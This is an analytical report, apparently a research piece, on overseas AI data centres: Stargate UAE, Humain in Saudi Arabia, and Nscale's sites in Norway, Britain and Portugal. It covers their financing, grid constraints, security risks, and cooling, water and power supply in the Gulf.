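PIF has also told its portfolio companies to draw less on state money, Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock. Humain plans to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis considers the timing difficult because investors would be buying into a company that is still in the middle of construction, with most of its spending ahead.

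Humain is also using its capital to attract customers. It plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. This is the clearest case so far of an investor that requires a local presence. A start-up that accepts these terms will be in Saudi Arabia for the funding, regardless of how quickly it could get power in Texas.

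The table sets the announced capacity of both programmes beside what they have financed, started and opened.

| Project | Announced | Financed | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW: mohamedbinzayed.ae, May 2025 | Cost of $30 billion, with no published breakdown of who has paid what: The Straits Times, September 2026 | 200 MW: Epoch AI, from an image of November 2025 | 0 MW: Epoch AI, November 2026 |
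| Rest of the UAE–US campus | 4,000 MW: U.S. Department of Commerce, May 2025 | Talks with possible tenants: Semafor, October 2025 | No figure; plan under revision: The Straits Times, September 2026 | 0 MW, as Stargate's first phase is the next milestone: EconoTimes, October 2026 |
| Humain | 1,900 MW by 2030 and over 6,000 MW by 2034: Hancock, September 2026. 3,000 MW by 2030: Arab News, November 2026 | $667 million in loans, from a framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW: Arab News, November 2026 | Neom campus, 360 MW when complete: Arab News, October 2026 | No figure for Humain. All Saudi data centres: 467 MW, early 2026: Hancock, September 2026 |

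### Training or inference

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model at either programme's sites. No computers appear to be running at Stargate UAE yet, so training one there would have been impossible. A year ago the UAE had only a few thousand advanced chips, far too few for a frontier run. Saudi Arabia is harder to assess because Humain publishes so little about its operations, but no developer has said that it trains a frontier model there.

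The partners describe Stargate UAE mainly as a site for inference. The launch statement promises "low latency inferencing" and does not mention training. The U.S. Department of Commerce said American cloud companies would use the campus to offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 km. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE would be able to connect its data to the world's most advanced AI models.

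Local demand is a better reason to put inference in Abu Dhabi, though, because being close to users matters little for chatbots. The UAE was to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The government wants AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations by 2028. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). Ministries and state oil companies may well insist that their data stay in the country, which OpenAI can promise only if it has computers there.

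But local demand can hardly fill the site. The UAE has about 11 million people, so 1 GW is around 90 watts per resident. Epoch AI expects the United States to have 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, or about 60 to 90 watts per resident, and American data centres also serve customers worldwide and train most frontier models. Emirati requests alone might keep the first 200 MW busy. The full gigawatt almost certainly needs foreign customers or a developer's own research, and a 5 GW campus would need them even more.

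G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services and has said that the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes notes that this figure is for potential reach and that G42's announcement names no overseas customers. If overseas customers do not come, OpenAI will have a large block of chips with spare capacity, and research would be an obvious use for it.

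The hardware would allow that. Epoch AI's projections imply that the first 200 MW could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ calculations per second at 8-bit precision, a fast and fairly coarse form of arithmetic. Suppose a training run gets a third of that speed in practice. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size of a recent frontier run, would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.7 × 10²⁰ per second) ≈ 600,000 seconds, or about seven days.

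The 10²⁶ run would take two weeks with 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but half as fast. A run ten times larger would take 10 to 20 weeks, which a developer might still accept. On the same assumptions, the 50 MW that Humain has set aside for its unnamed US customer could complete the 10²⁶ run in one to two months. These estimates are rough, and training also requires very fast links between the chips, which nobody has described for either site, but the size of the sites alone will not prevent training in the Gulf.

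The public commitments do not limit the campus to inference either. The US and UAE governments reserved its compute for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies), but that does not restrict what those companies may use the chips for. OpenAI describes Stargate as its plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which would cover training as well as inference.

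A better reason to expect little frontier training in Abu Dhabi is that OpenAI has larger sites in the United States. Abilene alone has four times the IT load of Stargate UAE's first phase. A developer normally wants its biggest run on its biggest cluster, close to its engineers. Smaller experiments and research inference are easier to move, so if development work comes to the Gulf, it will probably start with those.

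Even if no training happens in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to keep the weights of its best public models there, on machines that G42 probably owns, to fulfil Ellison's promise while Emirati data stays in the country.

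## Norway and other allied democracies as hosts

In July 2025, two months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, OpenAI and two partners announced Stargate Norway, a much smaller project in a NATO country. It would be OpenAI's first data centre in Europe. The site is at Kvandal, just outside Narvik, a port about 220 km north of the Arctic Circle with plenty of hydropower nearby. Microsoft has since replaced OpenAI as the customer. In November 2026, Norway's grid operator stopped reserving power for new data centres.

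### How Stargate Norway became a Microsoft site

The original plan, in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, was for 230 MW and 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs by the end of 2026, and possibly another 290 MW later. Nscale, the London company behind Monarch, would design and build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian investment group. OpenAI would be one of the first customers. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI intended to take about half of the capacity. The partners planned to start with 20 MW, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway*.

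In September 2025 Aker agreed to put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In March 2026 Nscale absorbed the joint venture. Nscale has since formed a company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the Narvik facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

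Microsoft signed an early five-year contract, worth $6.2 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale raises $1.1B round backed by Nvidia* (2025) and covering 52,000 GPUs according to European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*. In April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would also take more than 30,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, for delivery in 2027. Nscale had discussed capacity at the campus with OpenAI, but they never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

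Microsoft's two contracts probably fill the 230 MW campus. If the first 52,000 GPUs are GB300s, they need about 104 MW at the power per GPU expected for Stargate UAE. The 30,000 Vera Rubin GPUs need roughly 120 to 150 MW, bringing the total to 220 to 260 MW.

News reports still differ on who the customer is. In September 2026, Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) named OpenAI, and two days later The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) named Microsoft. The contracts show that it is Microsoft, which Aker (2026) had already called a key customer in Narvik in March. But OpenAI may still use the site. According to Quartz (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company was going ahead in Norway and would work with Microsoft to get compute there. OpenAI would then be Microsoft's customer and have no contract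 of its own with Nscale, but its model weights could still be in Narvik.

OpenAI's withdrawal probably had more to do with its budget than with Norway. It was also stepping back from a project in Britain, and its infrastructure plans had shrunk from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Techzine reports that renting through Microsoft costs OpenAI less.

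In November 2026 Microsoft declined an option to expand its Nscale contract for a site in Texas, according to Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026). The option was worth tens of billions of dollars and would have more than doubled that contract. The Narvik contracts remain in place, but Nscale has reason to worry about any cooling of Microsoft's interest, because Microsoft and Anthropic together account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

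### What Nscale has built so far

Less than half of the 230 MW is under construction. The Norwegian builder Hent has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW, one of 25 MW and two with a combined 75 MW. Fenstad reports that work has begun and should finish in 2027.

In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $790 million loan from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export lender. The loan supports 108 MW, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026). The lenders may provide another $790 million for a further 115 MW but have not committed to it. At Epoch AI's estimate of a typical cost, $30 billion per gigawatt, a 108 MW data centre and its computers would cost about $3.2 billion. The loan is about a quarter of that, so most of the money for the chips has to come from elsewhere.

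Nscale will miss the target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. It told National Technology News that it and Microsoft had jointly chosen a later date (*Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*). *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the chips were still waiting to be installed in late November.

Workers were already crushing rock to clear the Narvik site in November 2025, so the first 100 MW will take at least 14 months from then, and perhaps more than two years. The fastest American sites have reached 1 GW in about that time, so Microsoft is not getting capacity unusually quickly in Narvik.

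### Why northern Norway has cheap power

Kvandal, in northern Norway, has abundant hydropower, little local demand and limited capacity to send electricity elsewhere, according to Water Power Magazine. The limited transmission capacity matters as much as the hydropower because it helps keep local prices low. Norway has five electricity price areas, and power flows from cheaper areas to more expensive ones until the lines between them are full. The north then cannot sell any more of its surplus to the south, and its price falls below the southern one. Hydropower producers can hold water back for a while, but when their reservoirs fill up they would rather sell power cheaply than let water spill past the turbines.

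The low price therefore depends on surplus power remaining in the north. New lines to the south or enough new data centres would raise the northern price. At full power, the 230 MW campus would use about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A 1 GW site would use almost 9 TWh, nearly 6% of what Norway generates in a normal year.

Cheap power also saves the tenant less than the publicity suggests. Microsoft's first contract costs about $1.24 billion a year. If its chips draw 104 MW around the clock, every $10 off the price of a megawatt-hour saves about $9 million a year, less than 1% of the rent. The cold climate saves some more by making cooling easier.

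A yearly surplus also does not guarantee that the grid can take another customer. The surplus is a twelve-month total of energy, but a connection has to deliver a certain number of megawatts at every moment, including the coldest hour of winter, when Norwegian homes are using electric heating, and even if a major line has just failed. A region can have spare hydropower in most weeks and still have too little grid capacity for another 200 MW.

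### The full queue and the November freeze

On 9 November 2026 Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's transmission grid, stopped making new reservations of grid capacity for data centres. The pause will end by 1 August 2027, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Statnett also stopped work on pending applications to connect directly to its 420-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage in the Norwegian grid. It wants to keep the grid stable while it writes new technical requirements, according to *Norway's Grid Hits Pause* (Teige, 2026). Large data centres can disturb a grid because their demand may change by many megawatts within seconds.

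In 2026 data centres and other applicants asked for more capacity than Norway has ever used at one time, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Statnett* (2026). The energy minister called the amount "spinnvilt mye", or insanely much. Requests for another 18,000 MW came on top of the capacity that companies had already reserved or queued for, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Drawn continuously, 18,000 MW would come to about 158 TWh a year, roughly Norway's entire annual generation.

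Many of these projects will never be built. Statnett itself thinks large projects at an early stage of planning have inflated the queue, and in June it was considering charging for a place, according to *Statnett vil få bukt med «oppblåst» strømkø* (Sævold, 2026). In *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026), the head of the data centre industry's association similarly points out that joining the queue is free. The article also describes an estimate that the capacity already reserved for data centres can cover most of their growth.

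If that is right, Norway mainly needs to sort its applications, which should be quicker than building power lines. Tore Strandskog of NHO, the main employers' organisation, argues in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* (2026) that a fee and stricter tests of project readiness could clear the queue within months, whereas a licensing scheme for data centres would take years. This may be optimistic, since NHO's members would benefit from a quick solution. Even if nine-tenths of the 18,000 MW disappeared, the remaining 1,800 MW would equal almost eight Narvik campuses.

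The freeze also affects projects that were close to getting power. Only six of the 24 reservations due before 1 August can go ahead as normal (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*). The IT veteran Haakon Bryhni called the eight-month pause an eternity in the AI industry (Sævold, 2026, *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*). If a six-month delay costs a 1 GW site $3 billion, as estimated earlier, an eight-month delay would cost a finished 100 MW site about $400 million. Companies that have not yet ordered their chips would lose less.

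Nscale's largest Norwegian plan, for up to 1 GW at Hemnes in the Helgeland district south of Narvik, now looks a remote prospect. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, reported in June that other applicants would have to drop out before Hemnes could get its power. Even if they do, Statnett will not reserve grid capacity for Nscale while the freeze lasts. A gigawatt site would also almost certainly need a connection to the 420-kilovolt grid. Nscale wants another 140 MW at Ballangsleira, within Narvik municipality.

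Norwegian politics may be a more lasting obstacle. Grid companies have a general duty to connect customers who ask, so the government has had little say over which industries get the power. Evertiq reports that the government now wants to steer construction towards data centres that contribute more to society. A licensing scheme would let it do so. Data centres compete for power with smelters, new factories and plans to run a large gas plant in the far north on grid electricity. Households also notice if a big new customer raises the regional price. Disputes about energy can break up Norwegian governments. In January 2025 the Centre Party left the governing coalition over EU energy rules.

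The secrecy around Narvik's data centre may not have helped local support. Local councillors were invited to an extraordinary meeting about an unspecified industrial project, and had to sign confidentiality agreements and hand back their papers afterwards, according to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025). Secrecy can speed up a first decision, but residents who feel they weren't consulted have more reason to oppose the next one.

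### Britain and Portugal

Britain has had more trouble than Norway. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its project with Nscale, before it stepped back from Narvik, according to Knobloch in *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*. Microsoft was to be the main tenant of another Nscale site, in Loughton, Essex, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reported that Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October 2026. In *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, Patrizio (2026) attributes the withdrawal to electricity delays.

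Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026) reports that Loughton was to hold 23,040 GB300s and that its power connection might slip into the 2030s. Those chips would need only about 46 MW, so the site was not large by current standards. Nscale was partly to blame for earlier delays because it had failed to apply for planning permission, as National Technology News reported. Applying would not have made up for the missing grid connection, however.

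Portugal has been more successful so far. Nscale has a contract to supply Microsoft with over 12,600 GPUs in the first building of a campus at Sines, on the Atlantic coast. In May 2026, Nscale (2026) announced more than 66,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for Microsoft, starting in late 2027, and a €465 million investment in a second building of 200 MW. The second building would have twice the capacity now under construction in Narvik.

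These cases are weak evidence about allied countries in general because the same young company, Nscale, is building in all three. By the end of August 2026, only about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs it had contracted were active, according to EconoTimes. A more experienced builder might have done better in Essex or Narvik, but good management could not have prevented Britain's connection delays or Norway's freeze. None of Nscale's European sites comes close to a gigawatt. For now, allied Europe offers American developers useful extra capacity, but no substitute for a campus on the scale of Abilene or Abu Dhabi.

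### What an alliance changes

The best argument for accepting a smaller site is that the host is easier to trust. The landlord in Narvik is a private British company, whereas the UAE's national security adviser controls the landlord in Abu Dhabi. The Norwegian government would need a legal basis to demand data or equipment from the company, which could challenge the order in independent courts. The government could still win such a case, but quiet, arbitrary pressure would be much harder to apply.

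Norway also has strong reasons to protect American technology. It was a founding member of NATO and relies on the alliance for its defence against Russia, so helping to steal an American model would put its own security at risk. A 2021 agreement gives US forces access to Evenes air station and Ramsund naval station, both near Narvik. Norwegian intelligence has long watched Russia's Northern Fleet and shared what it learns with Washington, so the two governments already have channels for warning each other about spies or planned sabotage.

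Hosting in Norway also benefits European customers because the country, though outside the EU, belongs to the European Economic Area and applies most EU single-market rules, including those on personal data. Nscale originally advertised the site for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe". That sovereignty is limited, because the tenant, Microsoft, is American and US authorities can order it to hand over data that it controls abroad. The EU's AI Act raises separate questions about a developer's safety duties.

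In practice, American companies can send advanced AI chips to a Norwegian buyer without an export licence. This removes one possible delay and the risk that the US government will change its mind about a particular shipment. But it also means the government can't use a licence to impose security conditions, as it can for a Gulf site. The protection of model weights in Narvik therefore depends on Norwegian law and on what Microsoft has required in its contracts. Since 2025, Norway has required data centre operators to register and maintain adequate security, but it did not write those rules with the theft of frontier models in mind.

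If the American government checks only whether the host country is an ally, it could miss risks from the data centre operator's other customers. EconoTimes reports that Nscale, which houses Microsoft's chips in Narvik, is developing another data centre a few hundred kilometres away at Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, for ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok and also develops AI. The article gives no source, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, the arrangement need not be dangerous, but Microsoft would want to know whether the two sites share technicians, suppliers or remote management systems.

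Nscale's finances are another reason to assess the company as well as the country. The Narvik loan is secured, so if Nscale failed to repay it, the lenders could probably take over the project and sell it. Norwegian law offers some protection against a hostile buyer. In 2021 the government used its Security Act to stop a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, an engine maker that supplied the navy.

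The same power could be inconvenient for an American owner, because Norway decides for itself what threatens its security. Allied governments have taken control of foreign-owned firms before. Norway's military intelligence service may also collect cross-border communications in bulk, although encryption would hide the contents of most traffic to a data centre. The Statnett freeze, though not meant to harm American companies, is a mild example of how an ally's decisions can upset their plans.

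### Russian espionage and sabotage in the north

Norway borders Russia, which bases much of its nuclear submarine fleet just across the border on the Kola Peninsula. Russian intelligence was therefore active in northern Norway long before anyone planned a data centre there. In October 2022 the Norwegian security service arrested a researcher at the university in Tromsø who claimed to be Brazilian. The authorities identified him as a Russian intelligence officer, and he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. A data centre gives such agents new jobs to apply for, and because Narvik is a small town, Nscale and its contractors will have to bring in many of their workers from elsewhere.

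Attackers may find the equipment around a data centre easier to reach than the computers. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed. The head of Norway's security service later linked the attack to pro-Russian hackers. The attack did no serious damage, and the dam served a fish farm, so the incident is weak evidence of how well Norway protects its large power stations. But a site that runs on hydropower depends on dams, substations and long power lines, and Nscale controls few of them.

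Data cables are also vulnerable. In January 2022 one of the two cables between mainland Norway and the Svalbard islands failed, though the other kept the islands connected. The police suspected human activity but never charged anyone. In December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, which was carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor across a power cable and several data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finland seized the ship and prosecuted its officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage happened outside Finnish waters. The independent courts that protect a data centre's owner from the host government may also let a suspected saboteur go.

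Narvik is less isolated than Svalbard because cables can run overland to nearby Sweden. A cut cable would not give anyone the model's weights, and the harm it did would depend on how the site was being used. A training run could continue for days without an outside connection if its data was already on site, but customers would lose service at once unless Microsoft could send their requests to another data centre. It probably could for a site of 100 or 230 MW, a small part of its total capacity, but replacing a gigawatt in Helgeland at short notice would be much harder.

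## Cooling, water and grid reliability in the desert

A data centre is harder to cool in Abu Dhabi than in Narvik, where the climate is cold. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site with 1 GW of computers has to remove about 1 GW of heat continuously. Gulf summer air can reach 50°C, and Soliman told The National (2025) that cooling limits how large the region's AI sites can grow. The calculations below suggest that a desert site can afford cooling, and that supplying the site with power on summer evenings is harder.

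### From the chip to the outdoor air

In a liquid-cooled AI server, a metal plate with narrow channels, called a cold plate, sits on each chip. Pumps push liquid through the channels to carry the heat away. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, the liquid is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It can enter the rack at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. With that 10°C rise, a rack that draws 140 kW needs about 3.5 litres per second.

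The liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the building. In a heat exchanger it passes its heat to a second loop, which takes the heat towards the outside. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes the main machines that do the rest:

- A cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the remainder.
- A dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes, like a car radiator. It uses no water, but it cannot make the liquid cooler than the air.
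- A chiller is a large refrigerator. It can cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity, and it still needs a tower or a dry cooler to get rid of the heat.

Weather forecasts give the dry-bulb temperature, the ordinary temperature of the air. For cooling towers, engineers use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing past it. The drier the air, the faster the water evaporates and the lower the reading. A tower can cool its water to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, but never below it.

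Cooling towers work less well in humid air, even when it is not especially hot. Inland desert air at 45°C and 20% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 26°C, so a tower could cool water to about 30°C. On a coastal night at 36°C and 70% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 31°C, and the same tower could cool water only to 35°C. Evaporative cooling should therefore work better at Humain's site in Riyadh, in the dry interior, than at its site in Dammam, on the Gulf coast.

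Air-cooled servers need air much colder than either tower could provide, so they depend on chillers in a Gulf summer. Servers that accept liquid at 45°C need much less chilling. Masanet uses the rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring liquid to within 5°C of the outdoor temperature. By that rule, a dry cooler can supply 45°C liquid whenever the air is at 40°C or below, which is most of the year even in Abu Dhabi.

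An NVIDIA cooling director says the company's design needs chillers for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would surely need them for longer. If the air were above 40°C for six hours a day over four months, the chillers would run for about 720 hours, or 8% of the year. The owner would also have to buy enough chillers for the hottest hour, or slow the computers down during it.

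Stargate UAE's first phase will probably need chillers for more of the year than that. Like NVIDIA's other liquid-cooled servers before Vera Rubin, the GB300s planned for Abu Dhabi have cold plates only on the main chips. Fans cool everything else, so some of the heat will go into the room's air. For much of the year, the outdoor air will be too warm to cool the room.

Dust and salt also make cooling harder. Dust settles between the fins of a dry cooler and blocks the airflow, and it also falls into the open water of a cooling tower. Salty sea air corrodes metal fins. Operators can coat the fins, wash them and install spare coolers, at added cost. Gulf operators do not seem to have published how much cooling capacity they lose to dust.

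### Water or electricity

Evaporating 1 kg of water removes about 2.43 megajoules (MJ) of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so removing 1 kWh of heat takes about 1.5 litres of water (3.6 ÷ 2.43). A site that gives off 1 GW of heat releases 24 million kWh a day, enough to evaporate about 35,500 cubic metres of water.

The site needs more water than it evaporates because evaporation leaves minerals behind, which would eventually clog the tower. Operators drain some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, and replace it. At four cycles of concentration, the water in the tower has four times the mineral concentration of the fresh supply. Of every four litres that enter, three evaporate and one is drained. With 35,500 cubic metres evaporating each day, the site needs 35,500 × 4/3, or about 47,000 cubic metres a day, roughly as much as 90,000 average American homes use indoors.

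Other estimates differ, but not by orders of magnitude. NVIDIA puts the water use of conventional cooling towers at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or about 27,000 cubic metres a day for 1 GW. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated an air-cooled data centre in hot, humid Tampa, Florida, and found a WUE of 3.45 litres per kWh. At that rate, a site with a 1 GW IT load would use about 83,000 cubic metres a day.

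In the Gulf, much of this water would have to come from the sea. Desalinating 47,000 cubic metres a day at 3.5 kWh per cubic metre takes about 165 MWh, or a constant 7 MW, which is under 1% of the site's load. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which more computing needs more cooling water, more desalination and more energy. On these numbers the loop is real but small, since each gigawatt of computing adds only 7 MW of demand for desalination. Older thermal desalination plants use several times as much energy, though Abu Dhabi is replacing many of them with reverse osmosis, which uses a membrane to filter out salt.

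Avoiding the use of water for cooling takes far more electricity than desalinating it. Suppose a site with cooling towers has a PUE of 1.15 and a dry site with chillers has a PUE of 1.35. With an IT load of 1 GW, they draw 1,150 MW and 1,350 MW, a difference of 200 MW. The dry site uses about 100 kWh more for every cubic metre of water it saves, nearly 30 times the electricity needed to desalinate that water.

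*Datacenters in the Desert* (Hassan, ElZeftawy and Mahmoud, 2025) gives an electricity price of $77 per MWh for the UAE. At that price, the extra 200 MW used by less efficient cooling costs about $135 million a year. This adds only about 2% to the cost of the chips and buildings of a 1 GW site, which was around $6 billion a year in the earlier example. The extra power use matters more if the grid connection is the limit. With 1,350 MW available, a site can run 1,174 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.15, compared with 1,000 MW at a PUE of 1.35.

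Warm coolant narrows the gap between the two designs. In the Tampa simulation, replacing air cooling with a warm-water loop and dry coolers cut the annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and the WUE to zero. Tampa's summers are milder than Abu Dhabi's, so a Gulf site would probably do somewhat worse. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives a PUE near 1.10 for the best integrated liquid-cooled facilities, but that figure is not specific to hot climates.

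An operator might still prefer the dry design because it does not depend on a daily water supply. A site with cooling towers that lost its supply would have to slow down or stop once its tanks were empty, and desalination plants could be attacked in a war. The dry site needs little water beyond the first filling of its pipes. Masanet's upper estimate for filling one cooling loop, scaled up to 1 GW, is about 15,000 cubic metres, which the towers would use in eight hours.

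Coastal sites could also pump seawater through a heat exchanger and return it warmer. The Gulf reaches about 35°C in summer, which is still cool enough to draw heat from coolant at 45°C. But seawater corrodes equipment, and the warm outflow can harm marine life.

### What the Gulf operators have disclosed

No operator seems to have published a measured annual PUE and WUE for a large AI data centre in the Gulf. The available figures are company statements, design targets and general estimates.

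The strategy chief of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building Stargate UAE, told Arab News that the company's existing sites had a PUE of around 1.5 and relied mostly on recycled water (Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*). Intelligent CIO Middle East puts the company's PUE at 1.4. Both figures are plausible for the climate. Hassan and colleagues write that air-cooled desert sites often exceed 1.8, while evaporative, immersion and seawater systems are closer to 1.3 to 1.5, but they do not name the sites behind these numbers.

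Khazna's past results are a poor guide to how its AI sites will perform. Its AUH6 data centre in Abu Dhabi can support 17.5 kW per rack, and its sites in the emirate average about 8 kW, according to S&P Global (2025). A GB300 rack draws about 140 kW, so the new buildings need a different cooling system, which could be more efficient.

*Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a marketing release published by IT Business Net, gives a design PUE of about 1.18 for modern UAE data centres. This is a target, and operators normally learn a building's actual performance only after a full summer. PUE can also mislead when the cooling method changes. Server fans usually count as part of the IT load, according to the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, so removing them saves electricity but can make the PUE look worse.

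The cooling design of Stargate UAE is not public, and Epoch AI lists it as unknown. In October 2025, G42 (2025) announced the first deliveries of mechanical systems to the site but did not describe them. The best clue is Khazna's 100 MW site in Ajman, which Epoch AI considers similar. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, has approved that site's liquid-cooled design, according to TradeArabia's *Khazna gets key certification for region's first AI liquid cooling data centre* (2026). The certification covers the design documents, not the performance of the finished site.

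Oracle, which will help operate Stargate UAE, promises closed-loop cooling at new sites in four American states (Oracle (2026)), but that statement does not cover Abu Dhabi. "Closed loop" can also describe different systems. Masanet notes that some coolers keep their liquid sealed in pipes but spray water on the outside, where it evaporates. Estimating a site's water use therefore requires knowing how the final loop releases its heat.

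Humain has not published a cooling design either. Liquid cooling without water loss is possible in the Saudi climate. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that another company, XDS Datacentres, has installed immersion cooling in Riyadh and Jeddah that uses no water for cooling. In immersion cooling, whole servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Water is a sensitive subject in Saudi Arabia, where desalination provides about 70% of drinking water, compared with 42% in the UAE (Computer Weekly).

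### Supplying power through a Gulf summer

Air conditioning makes electricity demand in Abu Dhabi much higher in summer than in winter. Peak demand on the system of EWEC, the state company that buys and supplies the emirate's power and water, was 16.39 GW in 2022. At the time, EWEC expected the peak to reach 24.26 GW by 2030, MEES reported. Total demand was only 7.7 GW when clean sources first met 80% of it, according to TRENDS MENA's *Green energy meets 80 percent of Abu Dhabi demand*.

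A data centre runs all year, so it can use power plants that would otherwise stand idle in winter. In summer it competes with air conditioning for power, just when its own cooling needs the most. The warm-water design in the Tampa simulation had a peak PUE of 1.48, against an average of 1.25. At those values, a site with 1 GW of computers would draw about 230 MW more in its worst hour than on average. For comparison, all the participants in Abu Dhabi's peak load reduction programme together cut an average of 251 MW in 2025 (EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi Power Project More Than Doubles Average Load Reduction*).

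Abu Dhabi has been adding generating capacity quickly. EWEC had 18.95 GW installed at the end of 2022, and in January 2026 an official put the emirate's total at roughly 25 GW, producing about 100 TWh a year (Ibrahim (2026), in *AI, analytics power Abu Dhabi’s strategy for more efficient energy use*). The two figures may not cover the same plants, but they support the view that the Gulf states can build power stations fast. Supplying the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE should not be difficult.

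The later phases are harder to power because other demand for electricity is growing too. In May 2025 the UAE's energy minister called the power needs of data centres "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus' *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025). MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026) reports that EWEC expects electricity demand to rise by 70% between 2026 and 2033. The emirate's energy department expects demand to take until 2050 to double. Both forecasts can be right if most of the growth comes in the next seven years, when the AI campus would need its power.

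The UAE gets 68.3% of its electricity from gas and 22.9% from nuclear power, all of it from the four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi city. Barakah suits a data centre because it produces about the same power day and night. But it already runs near full output for existing customers. If a data centre signs a contract for Barakah's power, other plants have to replace what those customers lose, at night mostly by burning more gas.

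The government is therefore building gas plants for AI as well. TAQA, a large Abu Dhabi utility, has started work on a 1 GW gas turbine plant at Al Dhafra that will supply data centres. It costs about 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million), half of what Anthropic reportedly paid per gigawatt for generators in the United States, although the machines may not be comparable. EWEC had earlier planned for 2.6 GW of quick-starting gas turbines by 2027 and 2.5 GW of more efficient ones by 2028 (EWEC). New turbines also need gas, some of which the UAE has long imported by pipeline from Qatar.

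Solar power is much cheaper. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026) gives a contract price of $13.20 per MWh for a 2 GW solar plant at Al Dhafra. A data centre cannot simply buy power at that price, because Gulf rules generally do not allow private contracts between a power plant and a customer. Its operator has to buy from the state supplier or generate its own power. Solar plants also stop generating at sunset, when air conditioners are still running.

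Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-backed renewable energy company, is building a $6 billion project with EWEC that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. The partners launched it in January 2025 and completed its financing in June 2026, and it should start in 2027, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026).

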